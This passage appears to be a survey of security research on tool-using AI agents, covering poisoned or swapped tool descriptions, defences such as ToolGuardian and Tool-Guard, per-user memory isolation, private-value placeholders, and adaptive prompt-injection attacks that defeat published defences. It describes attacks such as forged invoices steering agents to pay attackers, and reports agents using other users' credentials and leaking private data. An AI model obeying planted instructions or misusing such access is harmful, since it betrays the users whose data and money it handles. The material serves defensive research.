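| Change after approval (a "rug pull") | The tool is harmless when the user approves it, and someone later changes its description or behaviour | Recording the approved version and asking again if it changes |
| Harmful code behind an honest description | The tool does what it advertises, but also something harmful | Inspecting and test-running the code, then checking each call |

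Obvious malicious instructions seem to be rare in tool descriptions. Kraishan scanned code from 14,353 registered servers and found none, which gives an upper bound of 0.027% on their prevalence. The scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories, and counting only those raises the bound to about 0.09%. It could also have missed disguised instructions.

*Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, that confirmed 76 malicious skills. Some were copies of one another, and some installed malware or stole data.

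### Changes after approval

Once a user has approved a tool, the agent's software typically doesn't recheck the tool's full definition before each call, according to *ETDI* (2025). A wallpaper tool could therefore start searching the user's documents for financial information without changing its name or version number.

The matching defence is pinning. The software stores a fingerprint of the approved description and code, along with the server's address, and asks the user to approve the tool again if any of them changes. Kraishan recommends pinning addresses and code packages, but didn't test how many attacks this would stop.

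Pinning could produce a lot of prompts. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 41% had changed their registered description or another detail without changing their identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. Most of the moves were probably routine, but nothing in the registry shows whether a move was routine or a takeover. The registry also doesn't record the descriptions of individual tools, so the agent's own software has to keep their fingerprints.

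### Harmful code and ToolGuardian

Existing scanners are poor at finding harmful code in otherwise ordinary tools. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested them on 5,727 real tools with malicious code added and on 1,147 repositories of tools presumed harmless. Averaged over 13 types of malicious behaviour, Cisco's scanner for MCP tools missed about 63% of the malicious tools and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless repositories. Accepting a flag from any of six scanners cut the misses to about 8%, but flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories. The 8% understates how often the scanners miss the malicious code itself, because many of the malicious tools would presumably have been flagged without it.

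Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, divide the problem into two stages. The first decides whether to admit a tool at all. It can draw on four kinds of evidence:

1. The tool's description and documentation.
2. A record of the tool's requests to the operating system while it runs.
3. The effects of running it on sample inputs, with imitations of outside services.
4. An analysis of its source code.

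Software converts this evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool can use the network", and applies written rules to them. One rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The software then rejects the tool or admits it with restrictions, with a warning, or fully.

Ravindran and Deochake tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, adapted from real tools without changing their descriptions.

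| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| + operating-system requests | 5/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 |
| + effects of test runs | 6/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 |
| + source code | 7/8 | 2/8 | 6/8 |

With descriptions alone, ToolGuardian rejected harmless and malicious tools equally often, as one would expect when the descriptions are honest. It was most accurate with the first three kinds of evidence together, making 14 correct decisions out of 16 (88%). But this counts restricting a harmless tool as correct, and ToolGuardian never fully admitted a harmless tool. The sample is also so small that missing two of eight malicious tools is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 7% to 59%.

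ToolGuardian's second stage authorises each call, much like the rules on individual calls in Progent and ToolFence. It compares the call with what the task permits and with earlier calls. For example, a database tool and a GitHub tool may each be harmless on their own, but ToolGuardian blocks the agent from copying database records into a GitHub project if the task doesn't allow it.

This stage decided all 20 test scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result mainly shows that the software follows its rules. A more informative test removed the rules about combinations. Without them, the system still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 that involved several steps.

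### Isolated planning

Shi, Wang and colleagues published a defence against poisoned descriptions, Tool-Guard, in June 2026. It is unrelated to ToolGuardian. Instead of trying to identify the poisoned description, it separates the tool that the agent is being steered towards from the descriptions that might be steering it. In the bank example, it would work roughly like this:

1. All the tools start on one list. The model reads their descriptions and proposes emailing the account details.
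2. Before the call runs, a language model makes two checks: whether the action fits the user's request, and whether its arguments come from the request or an earlier tool result. Neither check includes the tool descriptions.
3. The outside address appears in neither place, so Tool-Guard refuses the call and moves the email tool to a second list.
4. The model now plans twice, once with each list. With only the email tool, it should answer that no tool is suitable. With the others, it can propose the transfer, and the poisoned description no longer has an email tool to exploit.

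The email tool remains available on its own list, so the agent can use it if the user later asks for an emailed receipt.

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo by poisoning about 40% of the tools in each environment, mostly ones that agents rarely use. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 10 of 97 tasks without the defence and none with it. With only 97 cases, the true success rate against the defence could still be about 3%, and the measured rate averaged 0.8% over five repeated runs. The defence also reduced attack success to negligible levels on Agent Security Bench, but this is weaker evidence because the benchmark has known flaws.

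They also tested Progent and DRIFT, which use models to write their rules, and added text to the poisoned tool descriptions to mislead those models. The attacks still succeeded relatively often. A defence that keeps hostile tool results away from the model that writes its rules can therefore still fail if that model reads hostile tool descriptions.

An experiment with parts of Tool-Guard removed shows what the two lists contribute:

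| Version | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-Guard | 72.2% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks only | 55.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks, with suspect tools hidden | 62.9% | 41.2% | 3.1% |

The checks provide nearly all the security, while the separate lists let the agent recover after a refusal and finish the task. In a separate measurement without attacks, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long to complete tasks.

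The experiments assumed that the tools' code was harmless. The argument check also accepts values from earlier tool results, so an attacker's account number planted in a bill could pass.

### Comparing a description with the code

Song and colleagues tested a way to catch poisoned descriptions before an agent uses the tool. A language model first summarises the tool's code without relying on its description. It then compares the summary with the description and flags the tool if the description contains instructions or behaviour that the code doesn't support. A weather tool's code doesn't need to send emails, so an instruction to send one should stand out in its description.

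The experiment covered 503 tools, of which 377 had poisoned descriptions and 126 had honest ones. The best of five models, Qwen3-14B, classified 93.8% of them correctly. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned descriptions and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the honest ones, although the paper's error analysis lists 16 misses and 15 false flags, which would be 4.2% and 11.9%. All the tools had harmless code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find harmful code behind an honest description.

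### Why 93.8% accuracy can mislead

Because 377 of the 503 tools were malicious, a detector that labelled every tool malicious would have been right 75% of the time. A deployer choosing from a public registry will find mostly benign tools. The last column of this table shows what accuracy would be if 1% of tools were malicious and the error rates stayed the same.

| Detector | Malicious tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy if 1% are malicious |
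|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every tool malicious | 0% | 100% | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| Language model reading only the description | 0% | 91.3% | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% | 54.1% | 97.8% |
| Description–code comparison | 3.5% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 87.4% |
| Call every tool harmless | 100% | 0% | 25.0% | 99.0% |

The ranking changes completely, and the best detector by accuracy is now the one that never detects anything. Besides the miss rate and the false-flag rate, a deployer needs an estimate of how many of the tools under consideration are malicious. Together, these three figures give the share of flagged tools that are actually malicious:

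*π*(1 − *m*) / (*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of all tools that are malicious, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the share of harmless tools flagged. For the description–code comparison, the result is 96% with the test's mix of tools, 7% if one tool in 100 is malicious and 0.8% if one in 1,000 is. In the last case, vetting 10,000 tools would flag nearly all of the 10 malicious ones, along with about 1,270 harmless ones.

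For half of the flags to be correct at that rate, the detector could flag only about one harmless tool in 1,000. Showing that its false-positive rate is this low would require testing about 3,000 harmless tools without a false flag, and the test had 126. The deployer also needs to know how long it takes to review a flagged tool, because a reviewer with over a thousand false alarms may start approving everything.

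Improving the model wouldn't remove all of these false alarms, because many descriptions written in good faith are wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison on 19,200 real tools and found mismatches in about 10% of them, across 35% of the servers. Most often, the description overstated what the code did, which also caused nearly all of the false alarms in the experiment by Song and colleagues.

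Some of these mismatches matter even if nobody intended harm. One tool was described as converting PDFs locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking the user before placing a financial order but did not ask. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to inspect the tool than as proof of an attack.

### What vetting can't see

A tool can behave well during vetting and badly later, because its harmful code might run only on a certain date, for a certain user or after a certain sequence of calls. Test runs miss any branch they don't trigger. Source-code analysis can find some of those branches, but it may also flag code that never runs, and an attacker can disguise harmful code to evade it.

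Remote data is harder to vet. If a tool downloads its instructions each time it runs, a reviewer can see the download in the code but not what the server will send next month. If the whole tool runs on the developer's server, the reviewer may have no code to inspect. The developer can also change the tool's behaviour without altering its description, so a pinned fingerprint of the description would still match.

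If vetting misses harmful behaviour in a tool that runs on the user's computer, a sandbox can still limit the damage. The user can't sandbox code that runs on someone else's server, so their main protection there is to limit what data the agent sends and to check what the agent does with the reply.

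## Leaks between users and of private data: sessions and encryption

An agent can leak private data even if none of its tools are malicious and nobody is attacking it. In 2024, He and colleagues proposed separate sessions to stop an agent from mixing up its users, and encryption to keep private values hidden from the model. Session separation is still standard practice, but later researchers have mostly replaced the encryption with placeholders.

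### One session and one store per user

A language model doesn't remember earlier requests by itself, so an agent usually sends it the conversation so far along with each new message. An agent that serves many people has to send the right conversation. In the design by He and colleagues, this takes four steps:

1. The agent gives each user's session a unique identifier.
2. It stores the session's messages in a database under that identifier.
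3. When a new message arrives, it looks up only the history with the same identifier and sends both to the model.
4. It stores the model's reply under the identifier and returns it to that user.

The connection between the agent and the model is a weak point if all users share one account with the company that hosts the model. The company sees Alice's and Bob's requests as coming from the same customer, so it can't tell which reply belongs to whom. Asking the model to keep the users apart is unreliable because the model might make a mistake. Opening more accounts helps only until there are more simultaneous users than accounts. The agent therefore has to link its own session identifier to each exchange with the model.

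Even large companies can fail to keep users' data separate. In 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, as Xia and Park (2026) note in *SlotGuard*.

### Fine-tuning on users' conversations

Session separation stops working if the developer later fine-tunes one model on everyone's conversations. All users then share the trained weights, which don't record which user each piece of information came from, so the model can reveal one user's details to another.

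Model pollution, in which users' messages corrupt the model through fine-tuning, is hard to filter out because each message can look harmless by itself. It can also happen by accident, when the model learns behaviour that suits one application but is harmful in another.

Researchers disagree about whether agents make this problem worse. He and colleagues think they do, because an agent passes raw data from applications, such as a banking app, to the model. Kim and colleagues exclude attacks that extract training data from a model from their survey because, they argue, agents only use the model's inputs and outputs. That reasoning doesn't apply when a developer trains the model on the agent's conversations.

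The alternative that He and colleagues suggest, prompt tuning for each user, leaves the shared weights *θ* unchanged. Training adjusts only a small set of parameters *θ<sub>i</sub>* for user *i*, usually vectors placed before the text, to minimise

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*, *θ<sub>i</sub>*)

where the sum covers the requests *x* and desired responses *y* in that user's history. Alice's history can't affect Bob's answers unless the software loads the wrong parameters. This is cheaper than fine-tuning a whole model for each person, but the developer needs more access to the model than companies that rent one usually have. The user's messages also still go to whoever runs the model.

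### Separating long-term memory

Many current agents personalise their answers with stored notes instead of training. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory-software maker Mem0 tie each user's notes to a unique identifier.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without this separation. They used AppWorld, a simulation in which 99 users have accounts with apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and put 763 of the users' past logins into one shared memory. For each task, the software retrieved the five most relevant notes. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, these notes included someone else's login. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 29% to almost 100%. Only a separate store for each user brought it to zero.

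The agents rarely used the wrong logins they retrieved. A DeepSeek model used one in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note and 3 of 60 with another. So and colleagues then made the test harder by replacing the user's login for one app with another person's and presenting it as the user's own. Each of the seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. When the memory also contained the user's own login, the DeepSeek model used the wrong one in only 1 run, down from 31.

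Adding the owner's name to each login also reduced misuse, from 92 to 1 of 305 runs when notes were written as accounts of past sessions. However, much of the misuse returned when the recorded owner was wrong, so software should take the name from the system that verified the user's identity. When the memory contained only correct logins, naming owners led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks. So and colleagues recommend naming owners as a second layer of protection behind access control.

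Task completion rates can hide this kind of harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one, it used that person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted.

Software can separate users' memories by keeping a store for each user, filtering a shared store by owner, or checking who owns the memories that a search returns. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic users in which each of these methods could block leaks.

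The access check has to cover every way of reading the store. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that separated customers, and also groups of agents within each customer. One type of request, which fetched a note by its identifier, checked only the customer, so an agent could read notes belonging to another group of the same customer's agents. The developers fixed this the next day, and none of 36 further attempts succeeded.

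Complete separation isn't always practical, because a team may want its agent to reuse what it learned from one member when helping another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how this sharing can go wrong. In one example, a user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this as a note and later applies it to a colleague who means the calendar year. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, such notes spoiled 57% to 71% of later users' runs across three datasets. Yang and colleagues wrote the notes to conflict with the later tasks, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

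They then had a model remove personal preferences from each conversation before storing it. The rate fell from 57% to 6% for a workplace chat service, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% for two hospital databases. The hospital agent also stored the programs it had written, and the preferences remained in that code. In one of the hospital datasets, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would find hard to notice.

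Two further problems can arise even when each user has a separate store. An agent may bring up a private detail where it doesn't belong, such as a health problem in a work email. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* found that dividing memories by subject reduced such leaks in six of seven models when the subjects were fixed, and in all seven when they were chosen as needed. Summaries may also retain information from notes that the user has deleted, and *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deletion has to cover the summaries too.

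Gao and colleagues also show that a malicious tool can collect private memories from the arguments the agent sends it, without breaking the separation between users.

### Two kinds of encryption

He et al. proposed encryption for agents that don't keep sessions apart. The agent encrypts private values before sending them to the model, the model works on the encrypted versions, and the agent decrypts the result. The model couldn't do anything meaningful with text scrambled by ordinary encryption, so the researchers chose two kinds that allow some operations on encrypted data.

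Format-preserving encryption keeps a value in its original form, so an eight-digit account number becomes another eight-digit number. He and colleagues also want the model to be able to cut out part of the number, such as the last four digits. For every private message *m* and all positions *i* ≤ *j*, they require

*E*(*m*[*i*..*j*]) = *E*(*m*)[*i*..*j*]

Encrypting a slice must give the same result as slicing the encrypted message. A simple cipher with this property adds 5 to each digit and drops any tens, so 4 becomes 9 and 8 becomes 3:

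| | Account number | Last four digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40718823 | 8823 |
| Encrypted | 95263378 | 3378 |

The model sees only the second row. It returns 3378, and the agent reverses the cipher to get 8823.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic. For an operation ⋆ such as addition or multiplication, He and colleagues require

*φ*(*a* ⋆ *b*) = *φ*(*a*) ⋆ *φ*(*b*)

A scheme is fully homomorphic if it allows any function, any number of times. For a toy example, take the secret number 1,009. To encrypt a payment, add a random multiple of 1,009 to it. To decrypt, divide by 1,009 and keep the remainder. Here, $12 becomes 12 + 3 × 1,009 and $30 becomes 30 + 5 × 1,009:

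| | First payment | Second payment | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 30 | 42 | 360 |
| Encrypted | 3,039 | 5,075 | 8,114 | 15,422,925 |

Dividing 8,114 by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 42, and dividing 15,422,925 by 1,009 leaves 360. Encrypting 42 directly might not give 8,114, because the multiples are random, but either result decrypts to 42. This toy scheme works only for results below 1,009, and it isn't secure. Anyone who learns that 3,039 stands for 12 can subtract 12 to get 3,027, which is three times the secret number. Real schemes add random noise to prevent this, and they are much slower.

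### What the encryption experiment measured

He and colleagues gave agents 100 randomly generated tasks in each setting, first with encrypted data and then with the same data unencrypted. In the slicing tasks, they encrypted random strings of letters and digits with a simple substitution cipher. In the arithmetic tasks, the model had to pick the right encrypted numbers from a list and pass them to a tool that added or multiplied them.

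| Task | Model | Success with encryption | Success without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | gpt-3.5-turbo | 49% | 47% |
| Slicing | gpt-4-turbo | 55% | 57% |
| Arithmetic | gpt-3.5-turbo | 85% | 99% |
| Arithmetic | gpt-4-turbo | 89% | 94% |

The slicing differences could easily be due to chance. But with 100 tasks per setting, the margin of error on each difference is about 14 percentage points, so encryption could still have made slicing noticeably worse. The fall from 99% to 85% for gpt-3.5-turbo on arithmetic is too large to be chance, since a gap that size would occur less than 0.1% of the time if encryption made no difference. The 5-point drop for gpt-4-turbo could be chance. He et al. conclude that encryption doesn't substantially reduce usefulness, which seems too generous for gpt-3.5-turbo, whose arithmetic failures rose from 1 to 15 in 100.

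The experiment measured only usefulness, not secrecy, and the slicing requirement itself makes the secrecy weak. If a slice contains a single character, so that *i* = *j*, the requirement becomes

*E*(*m*[*i*]) = *E*(*m*)[*i*]

Each encrypted character then depends only on the original character in that position, so the cipher has to replace a given character the same way everywhere. In the account number, both 8s became 3s. An attacker who knows one account number that contains all ten digits and sees its encrypted form can read every other number encrypted with the same key.

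Standard format-preserving encryption avoids this by scrambling whole values. With nine-digit numbers, for example, the key selects one rearrangement of the billion possible numbers. The method needs a large set of possible values to be secure, and a single digit has only ten. Dworkin (2019), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, revised the US government's approved methods because of possible weaknesses with small sets, and NIST's *Methods for Format-Preserving Encryption* (2025) raised the minimum size for one method and dropped the other. But if the cipher scrambles the whole account number, the last four encrypted digits no longer correspond to the last four real ones, so the model can't usefully slice the encrypted number.

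An agent may not need homomorphic encryption for arithmetic. The model in the experiment only chose the numbers and the operation, and a tool did the calculation. If that tool runs on a trusted computer, it can decrypt the numbers, add them normally and encrypt the result. Homomorphic encryption is useful when the computer doing the calculation isn't trusted. Running an entire language model on encrypted data is slow. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 16 minutes for one run of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

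Prϵϵmpt itself treats private values in two ways. It encrypts whole values, such as card numbers, when only their format matters to the answer. When the size of a number matters, as with a salary, it substitutes a nearby number. If the true value is *x*, it chooses the number *i* with probability proportional to

*e*<sup>−*ε*|*x*−*i*|/2</sup>

where a smaller *ε* gives more noise and therefore more privacy. The model might see a monthly salary of $11,500 instead of $12,000 and still give sensible savings advice. In tests on translation and on questions about documents, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found little loss of quality. But an agent can't pay a bill with an approximate amount, and Prϵϵmpt can't recover the exact number unless it stores extra information.

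### Placeholders for private values

Current models aren't reliable enough to be given access to everything and trusted not to reveal private data, though that would be simpler. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent built with OpenAI's developer kit and GPT-6 Astra completed 96.9% of ordinary tasks but leaked private information in 45.0% of them. When each task was run five times, the agent leaked private information at least once in 54.1% of tasks.

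A placeholder keeps the real value from the model but lets the agent use it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, tested this with an agent that answers questions about hospital records. It works as follows:

1. Software on a trusted computer finds the private values and replaces each with a label, such as `h7` for a patient's number.
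2. The model, which runs elsewhere, writes a query that uses the label.
3. The trusted software replaces the label with the real number and runs the query.
4. It hides any private values in the result before the model sees it.

The alternative is one-way masking, which removes private values and never restores them. The table gives the share of trials in which a private value reached the model and the share in which the agent's query ran successfully.

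| Protection | DeepSeek: leaked | DeepSeek: query ran | MiniMax: leaked | MiniMax: query ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 97.8% | 78.5% | 94.5% |
| One-way masking | 0.3% | 59.3% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Labels for whole fields | 0.3% | 61.7% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Labels for private values only | 1.0% | 92.3% | 0.5% | 87.5% |

Replacing whole fields with labels worked barely better than masking, because it also hid the surrounding parts of past queries that the model needed as examples. Replacing only the private values solved this. Restoring those values was also essential. Without that step, the DeepSeek agent's correct answers fell from 84% to 5%.

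More precise labels depend on a detector that can tell which words are private. In a second test, on online shopping, labelling only the private values let at least one through in 7% to 12% of trials, compared with 0.7% when whole fields were labelled. Without hints about how the records were laid out, the detector missed at least one private value in 89% of trials. Li and colleagues also counted a leak only if the value itself appeared in a request, so the model might still have been able to infer private facts from the rest of the text.

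A model that sees a label such as "API key" in place of a real key may conclude that the key is missing. Xia and Park's SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with fake ones in the same format, and keeps the general shape of file names. On 200 workflow tasks, four models succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time with SlotGuard, compared with 93.5% to 100% on the original text. They succeeded 20.5% to 38.5% of the time with typed labels and 2.5% with generic ones.

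SlotGuard also tracks secrets that appear in pieces or inside longer text. None of 852 planted secrets leaked with SlotGuard, whereas 23.5% did with typed labels. The secrets came from 200 artificial sessions, so even if the sessions are independent, the true share of sessions with a leak could be about 1.5%. Real records may also contain secrets in forms that Xia and Park didn't anticipate. The basic replacement adds microseconds per step, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to leave it out.

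### Keeping passwords and keys away from the model

A model rarely needs to see a password or access key, even in disguised form, but these credentials often get into its input by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) found 1,708 security issues in 520 packaged skills. Debugging messages caused 73.5% of them. Printing a key to the screen during testing does limited harm in an ordinary program, but agent software passes printed output to the model. Models usually recognise credentials as sensitive, but *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent included a user's access tokens in an email.

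A vault stores credentials outside the agent. The model names the service to use, and trusted software adds the credential after the request leaves the agent's program. Deno Sandbox's proxy applies the same idea by swapping placeholders for real keys.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. They looked for credentials in the agent's files and settings, and sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive. They also checked that a genuine request to GitHub worked, because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed the other tests. All 16 checks gave the expected result. One connection to another service failed because the vault sent the key in the wrong part of the request, but this didn't reveal the key. Kenney and colleagues chose the checks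 themselves and didn't test every route, such as redirects between sites, so the perfect score isn't an estimate of how often the vault would fail.

The vault sends each credential only to the service it belongs to, and placeholder software needs a similar restriction. If it restores a patient's number in any tool call, planted instructions can make the agent send the placeholder `h7` to an attacker, and the software will fill in the real number. A patient's number may also have several legitimate destinations, so the software needs rules about where each value may go, like the rules that track where a payee's account number came from.

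An agent has all the permissions its credential grants, even if the vault storing that credential is perfectly secure, so Kenney and colleagues recommend giving each credential as few permissions as possible and checking each action separately.

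## Testing against attackers who adapt

Published attack success rates for agent defences mostly come from fixed attack texts, but a real attacker whose first email fails can write another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) compared fixed and revised attacks on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The benchmark's standard attack text never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence installed, but an automated search that kept revising the text succeeded in 75% of the cases.

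When a test reuses a fixed attack text, the user's task and the attacker's goal change from case to case, but the wording stays almost the same. Even across hundreds of cases, a defence can then score well just by recognising that wording, especially if its developers trained or tuned it on similar attacks.

### What to state about the attacker

The success rate of an adaptive attack is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says what the attacker knew, what they could access, what they learned from each attempt and how many attempts they had.

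| | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Doesn't know which defence is installed or what the user will ask | Has read the defence's code and the paper describing it |
| Access | Can only plant text | Has the model's weights |
| Feedback | Learns only whether the attack worked | Sees the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and any detector's confidence score |
| Budget | A few attempts, written by a weak model | Hundreds of attempts, written by a strong model or by experts |

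MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, Nasr and colleagues' search for attacks got past MELON in 76% of cases without information about how it works. The rate rose to 95% when they included that information.

The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter even more. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so the single-attempt rate badly understates what a persistent attacker could do. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and more than 99% with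 a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

Nasr and colleagues divide adaptive attacks into four families. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which changes to a text would make the unwanted response more likely. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for successful attacks. Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. Human testers work by trial and error and are often better than programs at finding a new approach.

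### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attack success against spotlighting and sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with fixed attack texts to above 95% with adaptive attacks, and against Meta-SecAlign it rose from 2% to 96%.

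The table shows results for the search attack, which could make up to 800 attempts per case. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: clean utility | Gemini: attack success, fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini: attack success, fixed → search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
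| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of these defences made little difference to a persistent attacker. PIGuard did best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

On GPT-5 Mini, however, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, even though Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness. Their version of spotlighting used only delimiters. The drop may be partly luck, because they ran the search only once per case and say its results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini's defences too.

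Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures aren't comparable between defences. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and mostly kept the benchmark from the defence's original paper. They tested only eight of the 12 defences on agents in AgentDojo. Their 100% success rate against StruQ, for example, was for making a model print a chosen phrase. Two of the other defences are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

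The paper also left out tool filtering and CaMeL. In most of its test cases, the planted text couldn't have changed a plan made in advance, so the attacks would have failed. The paper is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or filters alone, but it isn't evidence about defences that restrict actions.

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded to their attacks. At least one person succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares a large group of people with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

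A defence that people can break may still slow them down. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of the texts participants submitted worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. The difference could be useful if the service blocks senders after repeated failures.

### AutoDojo's weaker attacker

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo, published in June 2026, to make adaptive testing repeatable with few resources. Its attacker doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user will ask. A language model revises the planted text over six rounds, and the only feedback it receives on each version is the number of user tasks on which the attack succeeded. The same text has to work across different requests, as it would for an attacker who edits a web page and waits for agents to read it.

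They tested ten defences with five main target models on 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's bank, chat service and travel agency. The reminder in the table is a sentence before each tool result that tells the agent not to follow instructions in that result. The spotlighting uses delimiters.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: clean utility | GPT-4o-mini: attack success, fixed → revised | Gemini 2.5 Flash: clean utility | Gemini: attack success, fixed → revised |
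|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% → 52.4% | 63.2% | 50.4% → 34.7% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% → 40.4% | 63.2% | 45.0% → 29.6% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% → 46.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% → 36.2% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% → 49.4% | 63.2% | 41.9% → 30.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% → 28.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% → 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% → 15.4% | 35.1% | 4.6% → 6.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% → 33.4% | 59.6% | 14.4% → 26.5% |
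| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 57.9% | 1.5% → 3.6% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 66.7% | 3.9% → 9.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 28.1% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% → 4.4% | 59.6% | 3.3% → 3.9% |

The revised attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed text, mostly where the fixed text already worked well. To measure what revision adds, Ma and colleagues required the search to return a new text even if an existing one was better. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk.

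The rise in attack success against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini shows how a filter can fail. In one bank case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack text contained obvious commands, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The revised text contained no sentence that read as a command. It was close to a forged invoice, an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account as the payee, so PIGuard let it through unchanged and the agent paid.

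Developers could train PIGuard on AutoDojo's texts, but an attacker could then run the search again against the retrained version. To learn whether the training had helped, the developers would need fresh attacks, like the unseen set Apollo Research used to test Claude Code's auto mode.

CaMeL and ROPE held up best overall because they check where a value came from, and rewording a text doesn't change that. The few attacks that got past CaMeL were all in the travel agency. They may have involved the agent's recommendations to the user, which CaMeL isn't designed to protect. Progent, which doesn't track origins, did about as well as ROPE on Gemini but slightly worse on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues designed ROPE themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

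On GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks against DRIFT rose from about 10 (2.6%) to about 25 (6.4%). The true figures for DRIFT and Progent may be higher because, to save money, the search tried out attacks on versions with a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test.

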